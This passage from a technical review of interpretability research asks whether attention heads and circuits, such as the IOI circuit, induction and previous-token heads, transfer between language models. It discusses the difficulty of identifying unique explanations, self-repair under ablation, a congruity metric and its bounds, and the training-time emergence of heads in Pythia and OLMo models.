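*The Same But Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found that the same circuit emerged in an English model and a Chinese model that had no training text in common. Shared training text could explain why all the Pythia models develop the same types of head, but the cause here must be more general, such as patterns that both languages share or the way transformers learn.

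The match was incomplete where the two languages differ. English marks the past tense by changing the verb, and Chinese doesn't. On the past-tense task, Zhang and colleagues found components that mattered in English but not in Chinese. Functions seem to recur because models have to solve the same problem, rather than because every transformer ends up with a fixed set of heads.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared the IOI circuit with the circuit for Colored Objects, another task that requires the model to pick an answer from several candidates in the text. The two circuits overlapped substantially. Preliminary work in the same paper found virtually no overlap between the IOI circuit and the circuits for tasks without this structure, such as naming a country's capital or producing a larger number. This matters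 for comparisons between models too, because if all circuits overlapped, we would learn little from finding the same heads at work.

### Similar heads that matter in different ways

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) provides the main evidence against easy transfer. It compares three models that each use about a billion parameters per token. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers trained on different data. OLMoE 1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks.

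Xu looked for four of the head types in the IOI circuit, using only attention patterns to identify them. Xu then replaced the output of each group of heads with its average and measured how often the model's top prediction was still the correct name. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
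| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover heads | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |

Before any ablation, all three models preferred the correct name to the repeated one in more than 99% of sentences. All three had heads with the expected attention patterns, but a different type of head mattered most in each. Ablating random heads from the same layers usually had a much smaller effect, although ablating OLMo's name-mover heads had less than twice the average effect of ablating random ones. Xu concludes that the procedure for finding circuits carries over to new models, but the circuits do not.

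These results are a serious warning, but they don't show that the models lack common functions. Xu's test for name-mover heads only requires a head to attend to the right name, not to copy it, so the test doesn't distinguish them from negative name-mover heads. If the group in Pythia 1B contained both kinds, that might explain why the model did slightly better without those heads.

The result also depends on the measure used. Ablating the S-inhibition heads in OLMoE barely changed the top prediction, but it reduced the average logit difference between the correct and repeated names from 3.95 to 0.95. S-inhibition heads therefore mattered in all three models by at least one of the two measures.

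The results for Pythia 1B are also hard to reconcile with those of Tigges and colleagues, who found high ratios in both smaller and larger Pythia models. But Tigges and colleagues calculated what share of the direct effect on the logits comes from name-mover and copy suppression heads, while Xu measured how accuracy changes when name-mover heads are ablated and the rest of the model can adjust. Backup heads may hide the effect of this ablation in Pythia 1B, as they do in GPT-2 small.

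Xu's results on three other tasks raise similar issues. On greater-than, all three models chose a valid year 99.6% of the time. Ablating the five heads that attended most to the starting year reduced this rate by 69 points in Pythia 1B, but by less than 5 points in the other two models. In OLMo, the ablation mainly narrowed the gap between the logits of valid and invalid years. For sequences such as days and months, Xu looked for heads that attend to the latest item. Pythia's top candidate gave 91% of its attention to the token before that item and only 7% to the item itself. Xu infers that successor heads look different in Pythia. But Gould and colleagues define these heads by what they write, not by where they attend, so this head may not be a successor head by their test.

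Xu's claim that GPT-2 small can't do the IOI task looks wrong. Xu reports that the model prefers the correct name in only 57% of sentences, but Wang and colleagues found that it does so in over 99%. Xu chose the words so that each would be one token in the other three models, which may have put GPT-2 at a disadvantage. An error here wouldn't affect the comparison between the other models.

A more important limitation is that Xu had only one trained copy of each model, so the differences could come from the architecture, the training data or the random starting weights. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) explains why the starting weights matter. If researchers find a circuit in a model trained on data about a disease, they shouldn't treat it as an account of the disease until they have found it again in retrained copies. The same applies to claims about architectures, because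 without several copies of each model, nobody can tell whether OLMo and Pythia differ more from each other than two copies of Pythia would.

There is also some evidence that circuit wiring partly overlaps across models. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for modular arithmetic in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models, and found that they were 52% to 82% similar in structure. Its conclusion is tentative because up to half of the structure differs, and showing that anything is universal would require evidence from many more tasks and architectures.

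### What carries over between code models

In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) asked which aspects of a model's internal organisation transfer, rather than whether circuits transfer at all. The study compared two coding models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, on about 58 constructs in each of Python and Rust.

Wilam wrote many pieces of code that shared a construct, such as the "for" loop, but otherwise varied, and kept the neurons that were active in all of them. A second set of prompts used the word "for" in other ways, such as inside a comment. Wilam excluded the neurons that were also active there, since they presumably respond to the word. The construct's concept fraction is the proportion of neurons that remain. If 100 neurons are active for every loop and 70 of them are also active for the word alone, the concept fraction is 0.3.

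Largely the same constructs had a high concept fraction in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But for both languages, the concept fraction peaked about two-thirds of the way through the network in Qwen and about a fifth of the way through in DeepSeek. The number of neurons per construct also grew differently from layer to layer. For six Python keywords, Qwen had an early burst in layers 2 and 3, while DeepSeek had hardly any active neurons until layers 10 to 12.

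Wilam concludes that content is universal but its organisation varies between models. Researchers can use a list of constructs from one model as a guide to another, but they have to find the relevant layers again each time. This fits the view that functional equivalence does not depend on a component's position.

The study supports that view only indirectly, because a concept fraction measures how many neurons are specific to a construct, not what those neurons do. Two models could both have many neurons specific to "import" that do different things. Wilam also attributes much of the ranking to how ambiguous each keyword is. Both models process the same ambiguous words, so their rankings could agree even if they handle those words differently.

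The difference in depth needs checking too. Wilam used the same cut-off in every layer of both models, counting a neuron as active if its value was above 0.5 or below −0.5. If one model produces larger values than the other, this cut-off will select different proportions of neurons. DeepSeek's peak, in layers 6 and 7, also comes before the six Python keywords have more than a few active neurons, so the fraction there could easily be high by chance.

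Wilam tested whether ablating the neurons affects the model's predictions, but only for Python in Qwen. Seven constructs had enough neurons to test. For four of them, ablation clearly hurt predictions more for the construct than for the word alone, and the difference was larger than with random neurons. Two others passed by a small margin, and "break" failed because ablating random neurons had a stronger effect. Wilam did not run this test on DeepSeek, so the claim that the two models share content is based on which neurons are active, not on the effect of ablating them.

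## Whether functional tests can tell different computations apart

Heads in several models pass the same tests, but this is good evidence that they share a computation only if heads performing a different one would fail. Comparing outputs can't always tell computations apart, since the left-first and right-first programs for adding three numbers always give the same sum. Researchers therefore also look for circuits that reproduce a behaviour, or use interchange interventions to test a proposed algorithm. These stricter tests would distinguish different computations if only one explanation of each network could pass them.

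Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) tested whether this is true of networks small enough to search exhaustively. They borrowed a term from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data allow only one set of values for its parameters. Similarly, an explanation of a network is identifiable if no other explanation meets the same standards.

### Every explanation of one small network

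Their main example is a network that computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and a single output. An explanation has to specify which logic gates the network uses and which neurons act as those gates. One way to build XOR is

$$(A \text{ OR } B) \text{ AND NOT } (A \text{ AND } B)$$

so an explanation might be that one neuron detects whether at least one input is 1, another detects whether both are, and a third combines the results.

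Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations in two ways. The circuit-first search has three steps:

1. List every subgraph that connects the inputs to the output, and run each one as a network of its own, without the other neurons and connections.
2. Keep the subgraphs that compute XOR perfectly.
3. Go through each of these circuits layer by layer, and list every logic gate that fits each neuron's activations.

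The network contained 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

There are so many interpretations because a neuron's activations often fit more than one gate. Suppose a neuron's value is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 1 when both are 1. The neuron is an OR gate if every value above 0.25 counts as "on", but an AND gate if only values above 0.75 do. These choices multiply in a circuit with several neurons.

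The algorithm-first search starts from a formula like the one above. The researchers try every way of assigning its intermediate steps to neurons and keep the assignments that pass all possible interchange interventions. They tried only two formulas on this network, and both passed, with 159 successful assignments in total.

The two searches returned 45,702 explanations of one tiny network. Most of them conflict because they describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons.

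### How different are the explanations?

These numbers probably overstate the problem. Méloux and colleagues also give detailed results for another XOR network, on which they tried 56 formulas. Four of them passed. One was the formula above, and another was

$$\text{NOT } \big((A \text{ AND } B) \text{ OR NOT } (A \text{ OR } B)\big)$$

This formula uses the same neurons as the first and differs only in what counts as "on". A neuron that stands for "not both inputs are 1" in the first formula stands for "both inputs are 1" in the second. Most people would call these the same algorithm with different labels. The other two formulas are a similar pair, but both add a redundant check that at least one input is 1.

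The number of explanations also depends on how demanding the test is. For this second network, the algorithm-first search tested candidates with interventions and found 12 perfect assignments. The circuit-first search found 114,230 interpretations, but its test was weaker, since a gate only had to fit the recorded activations. The two searches consider different candidates, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable.

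Some of the remaining ambiguity may come from the network rather than the tests. Two neurons in its first hidden layer both track whether at least one input is 1, and either can fill that place in the formula. Sun and Toneva prove that the same thing can happen with whole algorithms. For any two circuits with the same outputs, we can build a network that runs both and averages the results. Both circuits are then correct simplifications of that network, so there is no single answer to which algorithm it uses.

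### Does the problem get worse in larger networks?

Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with two to five neurons in each hidden layer. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The true numbers are higher, because they searched only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network.

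Training a network on several tasks at once, by contrast, reduced the number of explanations. The number fell significantly as the logic gates that a network had to compute rose from one to four, but adding a fifth and a sixth made no further significant difference. Language models perform a huge number of tasks, which might restrict the possible explanations, but they are also vastly larger than these networks.

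Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to large language models, but argue that anyone who believes they don't apply should show why the problem would disappear. They also tested a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers, which have only three neurons each, contained 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the full network must have at least 3,209. This result concerns only the location of the computation, and it comes from a part of the network as small as the XOR networks.

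Rival explanations may also be unusually easy to find for XOR, because a proposed gate has to fit only four possible inputs (apart from the random noise that the researchers added). A task with thousands of inputs would rule out more candidates, at least if the researcher tested enough of those inputs.

### What this means for comparing models

Non-identifiability can make two networks look more or less alike than they are. Two networks that both pass the test for algorithm A may have less in common than that result suggests if one also passes for B and the other for C. Conversely, two networks may work in the same way even if one team explains the first with A and another explains the second with B, because each team might have found the other's algorithm if it had looked.

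An explanation may not have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that allows this. They cite a dispute in which Makelov and colleagues objected that interventions on a network's internal states can activate normally dormant pathways, and so misrepresent how the network works. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that the resulting explanation still predicts and controls the network's behaviour. That is a reasonable defence of an explanation as a tool. But the claim that two components perform the same computation is about how they work, so a useful explanation of each isn't enough to support it.

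Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. In these experiments, several explanations were often equally simple, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that an explanation based on a different algorithm should be rejected just because it uses one more neuron.

### Components that compensate for a missing one

The tests can also fail in the other direction, by making an important component look unimportant. After an ablation, other components may change their outputs and make up for part of the loss, which researchers call self-repair or the "Hydra effect". *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* traces the second term to McGrath and colleagues, who found that backup heads contribute more once an important head is gone.

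For example, when Wang and colleagues ablated the name-mover heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, the logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads do most of the copying in the intact model.

Ablation can greatly underestimate a head's contribution when backup heads compensate for its removal. Suppose a head contributes 2.0 to a logit difference of 3.5, and backup heads add 1.8 once it is removed. The difference falls only to 3.3, so the measured effect is 0.2, a tenth of the head's contribution.

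Redundancy can hide a component's effect even if nothing else changes. If two pathways each deliver the answer and either is enough, removing one makes little difference. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives the example of Llama-2 7B, where several pathways write the answer at the same time during step-by-step reasoning.

For this reason, a difference between two ablation results doesn't prove a difference in function. Ablating the same head could have a large effect in a model without backups and almost none in a model with them. Measuring a head's direct effect on the logits by path patching avoids the problem, because the later heads still receive their normal input and so don't compensate. Researchers can also ablate a head together with its likely backups, but they have to find the backups first.

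### Different circuits with a shared core

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (June 2026) examines whether real language models also have many valid circuits for one task, a question Méloux and colleagues left open. It studies five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task is to continue a meaningless sequence by copying. For example, after A B C D, some unrelated tokens and another A B C, the model should predict D. The actual prompts use a five-token prefix and ten unrelated tokens before the prefix returns.

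The task is the same in all five conditions, and only the tokens differ. They come from one of four frequency bands, ranging from rare to common in Pythia's training text, or from a control mixture of all four. The researchers searched for a circuit three times in each condition, using new tokens each time, which produced 15 circuits per model and 75 in total.

The search procedure starts with the full network and tests its connections one at a time. It replaces a connection's value with the value from a corrupted prompt, in which random tokens replace the repeated prefix. If the model's predictions barely change, the procedure deletes the connection. The resulting circuits were good by the usual standards. In the four larger models, each kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy, and removing any of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to almost zero.

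The table shows how much the circuits differ. Overlap is the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. The last two columns show how many percentage points of accuracy a model gains when the researchers add more connections from one band's circuit to those found in all five conditions.

| Pythia model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on the same band | Gain on other bands |
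|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 | 73.3 |

In the largest model, two circuits for the same band had an overlap of only 0.385. Circuits for different bands overlapped almost as much, so most of the variation came from repeating the search, not from changing the band. A low structural overlap between circuits from different models therefore means little unless we know how much the circuits from two searches on a single model would overlap.

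The gains suggest that the differences have little effect on what the circuits do, since connections from a circuit for rare tokens helped almost as much with common tokens, and vice versa. However, although the paper says that the test adds only connections found in a single condition, the gains are as large as the whole gap between the shared core and the full circuit. The test therefore seems to have added everything outside the core, including connections shared by three or four conditions, which would be expected to help in more than one condition. The conclusion probably still holds, because the paper also reports that connections found in only one condition add almost nothing.

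The connections the circuits share are enough for the task if "shared" isn't defined too strictly. The connections found in all five conditions gave 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model, but only 14% in the largest. Those found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in the four larger models. This core contains the previous-token heads and induction heads of the standard copying mechanism.

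Many studies test a circuit by choosing a set of components and keeping all the connections that lead out of them. The strict core's accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher under this test than when only the connections selected by the search were kept. An incomplete circuit can therefore look nearly perfect under the more lenient test.

### Would these tests have found a real difference?

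The researchers checked whether functional tests can tell different computations apart by using a task with two different solutions. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that begin with one of two cues. After one cue, the model must copy a token from the prompt, and after the other, it must ignore the prompt and recall a memorized answer. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating attention heads damaged copying but not recall, while ablating feed-forward layers damaged recall but not copying.

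The procedure detected the difference in all six models. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.789, compared with 0.211 for different rules, and connections from one rule's circuit gave no benefit on the other rule. The procedure's failure to find such a difference between rare and common tokens is therefore informative. However, the two rules are so unlike each other that they are easy to tell apart, so this result doesn't show that the procedure could distinguish two similar ways of copying.

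Another part of the evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers replaced the model's internal state at the last token with its state from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted state at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band. But this figure comes from the layer where the replacement worked best, which was late in the network (layer 23 of 24 in one model). By then, the state probably contains the answer, so inserting it would transfer the answer regardless of how the model had found it. The result therefore shows that the models store answers in a common form, but not that they reach them by the same steps.

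The main pattern held on a second task, subject-verb agreement, where connections found in at least three conditions again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. The copying results were less clear under a different kind of ablation. When the researchers replaced activations with their averages, connections in the largest model helped other bands only about two-thirds as much as their own, although the difference was not statistically significant.

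The study therefore supports only half of Méloux and colleagues' conclusion. It finds many valid circuits in real language models, but they seem to be different selections from one mechanism rather than rival algorithms. How many algorithms would fit the same model remains open.

### Comparing models without naming the algorithm

All these tests require someone to propose what a component or circuit does. Sun and Toneva's method compares two models without such a proposal. Its starting point is that two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those models, so the method generates a sample of them:

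1. Find the parts of each model that make no difference to the task.
2. Alter these parts to produce variants. Since the circuit stays intact, every variant should still use the same algorithm.
3. Pick two variants of each model, run all four on the same inputs, and record their internal states.
4. Check whether the first model's variant is closer to its sibling than to a variant of the second model. Do the same for the second model.
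5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times.

If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the proportions of rounds in which each model's variants are closer to their siblings, then

$$\text{congruity} = 1 - |p_1 + p_2 - 1|$$

When the two models have the same implementations, siblings are closer about half the time, so both proportions are about 0.5 and the congruity is about 1. When siblings are always closer, both proportions are 1 and the congruity is 0. If $p_1$ is 0.9 and $p_2$ is 0.8, the congruity is 0.3.

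To measure how close two models are, the method looks for the linear map that best turns one model's internal states into the other's, and then does the same in the opposite direction. With $H_1$ and $H_2$ for the states of all layers, the distance is the larger of the two errors:

$$d = \max\Big(\min_A \lVert A H_1 - H_2 \rVert,\ \min_B \lVert H_1 - B H_2 \rVert\Big)$$

Neither $A$ nor $B$ may lengthen any vector. The linear maps allow for the different coordinates that models use.

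The formula for congruity is flawed because a high $p_1$ can cancel out a low $p_2$. Suppose the first model's variants are nearly identical, while the second model's are scattered around them in all directions. The first model's variants are always closest to each other, so $p_1$ is 1. The second model's variants are closer to the cluster in the middle than to one another, so $p_2$ is near 0. The congruity is then about 1, although the two sets are easy to tell apart. Researchers could avoid this by reporting the two proportions separately.

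### Six algorithms for one task

Sun and Toneva first tested the method on their six hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. One sorts the list and checks that the gaps between neighbours are all equal. Another sorts it and checks that odd and even numbers alternate. A third leaves the list unsorted, replaces each number with a count of the smaller numbers in the list, and looks for repeats.

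They compiled each algorithm into a transformer and trained 100 new transformers to respond to interchange interventions in the same way. The new models had 2 to 6 layers, 2 to 8 heads per layer, and internal states of 32 to 2,048 numbers. Congruity was still high between models with the same algorithm, but it averaged only 0.43 between models with different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the sorting models and those with the two algorithms that look for duplicates.

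This result is impressive because the score seems to reflect the algorithm rather than the size or shape of the network, even though all the models give almost the same answers and their architectures vary widely. But training deliberately gave all 100 versions of an algorithm matching intermediate steps. Models that find an algorithm by ordinary training might represent it in less similar ways, so the method may not work as well on them.

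### Algorithm or model family?

Sun and Toneva used the indirect object identification (IOI) task to run a test on ordinary language models. They made ten variants of each GPT-2 and Pythia model by replacing the outputs of the attention heads outside its IOI circuit with those heads' outputs on a sentence with the two names swapped. Across 200 sentences, congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

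Sun and Toneva based their expected grouping on work by Tigges and colleagues and by Merullo and colleagues, who had studied what the heads do. The agreement shows that congruity can reproduce the results of functional analyses, but not that it can correct them. This is still useful when a functional analysis would take too long. If the earlier researchers had overlooked a difference within the Pythia family, however, a low score there would have counted as a mistake.

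A more serious problem is that every pair of models from different families also differs in architecture and training data. For example, GPT-2 and Pythia encode token positions differently and were trained on different text. A score that measured only these differences would produce the same two groups. Congruity was high even between Pythia models of very different sizes, so it isn't simply a measure of size, but differences in architecture or training data could still explain the grouping.

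Another of their experiments adds to this worry. They compared GPT-2 predicting the next token of ordinary text with GPT-2 naming parts of speech, such as "noun" for "tree". Congruity was 0.48 across all tokens, and significantly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which they had expected to depend mostly on grammar. Two different tasks in one model therefore scored far higher than one task in two model families. The numbers are hard to compare because the experiments used internal states from different sources, but this is what we would expect if the score partly measures whether both sides come from the same model.

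Certain Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to certain GPT-2 models, which suggests that the score measures more than model family. To test whether it reflects the algorithm, researchers could compare models that share an architecture and training data but use different algorithms, or models from different families that use the same algorithm.

### What the theorems guarantee

Sun and Toneva also prove two bounds that relate the similarity of internal states to the similarity of algorithms. They measure the distance between two interpretations by comparing their sets of implementations. For each implementation in either set, they find the nearest one in the other set, and they take the largest of these distances, $d_{\text{interp}}$. The upper bound is

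$$d_{\text{interp}} \le \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + d + 2\omega + \delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the models' internal states, and $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ measure how much the implementations of each interpretation can differ from one another. $\Delta$ is an upper bound on the difference between the models' outputs, and $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are upper bounds on how far each layer is from being interchangeable with the output by a linear map. $\omega$ is the error from using internal states to represent the circuit.

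Similar internal states therefore guarantee similar algorithms only if the other terms are small. They won't be small for an abstract description such as "sort, then check", because very different networks can implement it and $\kappa$ is large, so the bound is most informative for detailed descriptions.

The lower bound should do the opposite and show that models with very different internal states must use different algorithms:

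$$d_{\text{interp}} \ge \frac{d - (\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta)}{L + 1}$$

where $L$ limits how much a change to the circuit can affect the internal states. But one of the paper's own lemmas proves, under the same assumptions, that $d$ can't be larger than $\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta$. The right-hand side is therefore never above zero, and the bound says only that a distance can't be negative. This happens because the theory requires every layer to be close to a linear copy of the output. If two models give similar outputs and their layers contain little else, their internal states can't differ much. As stated, the theorem can't show that two models use different algorithms, so the case for congruity rests mainly on the experiments.

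### What the method adds and what it assumes

Researchers can use congruity to compare models without knowing their algorithms, and it accounts for intermediate steps that a test of outputs would miss. Sun and Toneva suggest that if a small model and a large one have high congruity, researchers could interpret the small one and apply the result to the large one. The score doesn't identify the shared algorithm or show which heads in the two models correspond. Researchers would still need a functional test to find out whether both models have a previous-token head.

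Researchers using the method also still have to choose a level of detail. Sun and Toneva explain that this choice depends entirely on how the researcher makes the variants. The comparison is detailed if the variants differ only in a few unused heads, and much coarser if they include every network that sorts a list. Two researchers who make their variants differently could get different scores for the same pair of models, and both could be right.

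Self-repair also causes problems in step 1. Researchers usually find the parts that make no difference to a task by ablating or patching them one at a time. A backup head can appear to make no difference because it does little while the main heads are working, and a main head can appear to make no difference because its backups replace it. If researchers then alter such heads together, the variant may no longer use the original algorithm, although the comparison assumes that it does. Checking that each variant still gives the right answers would catch some of these cases, but not those in which another mechanism has taken over.

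## What training trajectories add

Functional tests and congruity both leave some doubt about whether two components perform the same computation. The components' developmental trajectories might provide further evidence. A component's developmental trajectory is the curve of its functional score over training, and researchers can plot it for any model whose developer saved checkpoints along the way.

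Similar training trajectories might be part of what makes two components the same, in which case a head with a different history would be a different kind of head. Or they might only be evidence that the components are the same. The first claim is hard to defend, because a network given copied weights performs the computation without any training.

Trott makes only the second, evidential claim, that a match on one of the other axes "might also strengthen our confidence" that circuits are the same. Trott's remark that circuits with similar trajectories seem more alike is trivially true if it only means that they have one more thing in common. The evidential claim is more interesting because it could be wrong.

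### Previous-token heads in 36 models

To see how closely trajectories match, Trott studied previous-token heads in Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Each size had nine training runs with different random seeds. Trott took 16 checkpoints from each run and computed every head's previous-token score on sentences from the Natural Stories Corpus, a set of ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. A model's trajectory is the score of its highest-scoring head at each checkpoint.

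In all four sizes, the score began to rise around step 1,000, when the models had seen roughly 2 billion tokens. A single smooth curve that depends only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation across all 36 models. The average correlation between the trajectories of two models was 0.99 when they were the same size and 0.95 when they were different sizes. In Pythia-14M, where Trott checked each story separately, the choice of story made almost no difference.

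The differences between model sizes were small but systematic. Larger models started earlier, rose faster and reached a higher peak. Some of the difference in peaks may come from comparing only the best head in each model. Pythia-14M has 24 attention heads and Pythia-410M has 384, so the best head in Pythia-410M would tend to score higher even if large models were no better at producing such heads. Trott could check this by drawing random sets of 24 heads from the larger models.

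The heads' positions were less consistent. In Pythia-14M, previous-token heads tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Across model sizes, Trott found some evidence of a peak in the middle layers, and later layers paid less attention to the previous token on average, but relative depth was a poor predictor overall. Dividing each head's attention to the previous token by its attention to the current one changed the positional results but not the developmental ones.

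Trott calls the previous-token score "purely behavioral", since it doesn't test whether the rest of the model uses what the heads write. This also matters for timing, because a head's attention and its output can mature at different points in training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) follows one head of a 160-million-parameter model through training. At step 2,000 the head gave less than 1% of its attention to the position it favours in the trained model. At step 3,000 it gave that position 85%, close to the final 93%, so the head would look nearly finished from its attention alone. But a measure of what the head writes had reached only −1.3, about a fifth of its final value of −6.2.

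### What the seeds vary

The runs differ in the composition of their training batches as well as their initial weights, although Trott's essay describes them as having the same data. The seed determines both, according to *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), the paper that released the runs. The training software shuffles the documents before packing them into sequences of about 2,000 tokens, so each run trains on sequences that no other run sees.

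The agreement between seeds is more impressive because it held when both the order of the text and the starting weights changed. But because both changed together, we can't tell from these runs how much each contributes to the small differences that remain. All the runs used the same collection of English documents, batch size and number of steps, and runs of the same size shared all their settings. We therefore can't tell from the study whether previous-token heads would still appear at 2 billion tokens in a model trained on other text or with other settings.

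### When other kinds of head emerge

The best-known result on timing comes from Olsson and colleagues, who analysed 34 transformers and found that every model with more than one layer changed abruptly early in training, when its induction heads formed. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, puts the change at about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In-context learning rose from below 0.15 nats (a unit of prediction error) to about 0.4, regardless of model size. Trott also cites a 2024 study by Singh and colleagues as evidence that induction heads follow similar trajectories in different models.

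Other papers give different numbers when summarising Olsson and colleagues' result. Tigges and colleagues give 2 to 5 billion tokens, while *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) gives 1 to 3 billion. Even an abrupt change takes time, so two studies could report different timings for the same head if they define "emergence" by different parts of the rise.

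Tigges and colleagues tracked when four kinds of head develop in Pythia models by adding up the functional scores of all the heads in a circuit at each checkpoint. They rescaled each curve, so it shows when a function develops but not the function's strength relative to others. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed heads through training in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. Xu also timed the development of attention sinks, heads that attend mostly to the first token whatever the text. The table combines these results with Trott's.

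| Kind of head | Models | Training tokens at emergence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | Pythia, 14M to 410M | About 2 billion |
| Induction | Pythia, 70M to 2.8B | Soon after 2 billion |
| Successor | Pythia, 70M to 2.8B | About the same time as induction heads |
| Name-mover | Pythia, 70M to 2.8B | 2 to 8 billion |
| Copy suppression | Pythia, 70M to 2.8B | About the same time as name-mover heads, at varying speeds |
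| Induction | OLMo 1B | 23 billion |
| Induction | OLMoE 1B-7B | 20 billion or earlier |
| Attention sinks (half of all heads) | OLMo 1B | 264 billion |
| Attention sinks (half of all heads) | OLMoE 1B-7B | 419 billion |

The Pythia rows fall within the first 3% of training. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) adds another kind of head, which seems to help a model work out which meaning of an ambiguous word applies. It reports similar trajectories for these heads in Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M.

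OLMo's induction heads appear to form several times later than Pythia's, though part of the gap may come from the measurements. Xu counts a head as part of the induction circuit once it attends to the right token at least 50 times as much as a uniform baseline. Xu also had no OLMo checkpoint between 10 and 23 billion tokens. OLMoE's earliest public checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens, so its induction heads could have formed much earlier than the table shows.

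Xu also expresses the timings as a share of each model's training, and by that measure all three formed their induction and previous-token heads within the first 0.3% to 2.1%. This makes the models look more alike, but it isn't clear that share of training is the right measure, because the planned length of a run can affect its early stages only through settings such as the learning-rate schedule.

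### Functions and heads have different histories

A curve like Trott's follows the best head at each checkpoint, which may not be the same head throughout. Trott also plots individual heads for Pythia-14M, where previous-token heads emerged at roughly similar checkpoints in every seed. In longer runs, heads sometimes replace one another, and Xu found that this affects most of the induction circuit. Of the heads that appeared in either the early or the final circuit, only 29% to 33% appeared in both.

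Some of the early heads turned into attention sinks, and ablating them late in training no longer affected the model's ability to continue repeated text. Others turned into duplicate-token heads, and ablating those still affected it. A model can therefore develop induction smoothly even though few of its heads do. Similar curves for two models suggest that the models acquired a function at similar times, but they provide little information about any particular pair of heads.

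Individual neurons seem to be more stable. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, compared five GPT-2 small models trained from different seeds. They recorded every neuron's activations on 5 million tokens and found the neuron in another model that correlated with it most. To allow for chance, they subtracted from that correlation the best one they could get after randomly mixing the other model's neurons. They called a neuron universal if the difference was above 0.5.

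By this standard, 4.74% of neurons were universal after 100,000 training steps, 5.56% after 200,000 and 5.71% after 300,000. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, rising to more than 90% in the last two layers. Nandan and colleagues conclude that universal neurons emerge early, but their first checkpoint is a quarter of the way through training, so the data can't show when most of these neurons formed. A neuron also counts as still universal even if its counterpart has changed.

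They also found that ablating the universal neurons changed the models' predictions much more than ablating the others. This result needs checking, because the other neurons make up about 95% of the total, and it would be surprising if removing all of them hardly changed a model's predictions.

The study supports a limited form of universality. A small group of neurons responds to the same text in separately trained models, and the developmental data show that this match in responses lasts for most of training. The great majority of neurons have no close counterpart.

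### Seeds that learn at different times

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found much less agreement on timing in a more recent study of the Pythia seeds, *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They used ten runs for each of five model sizes, including those Trott studied. They gave the models prompts that required, for example, repeating an earlier sequence, completing a pattern or identifying an indirect object. For each run, they looked for the first checkpoint at which the correct token was the model's top prediction.

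On the repetition task, this point varied widely between seeds at the same model size, and some of the smaller models never reached it. All ten runs with 160 million parameters reached it, and so did all ten with 410 million. Larger models learned earlier on average. In each run examined, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next, just as the relevant attention patterns appeared.

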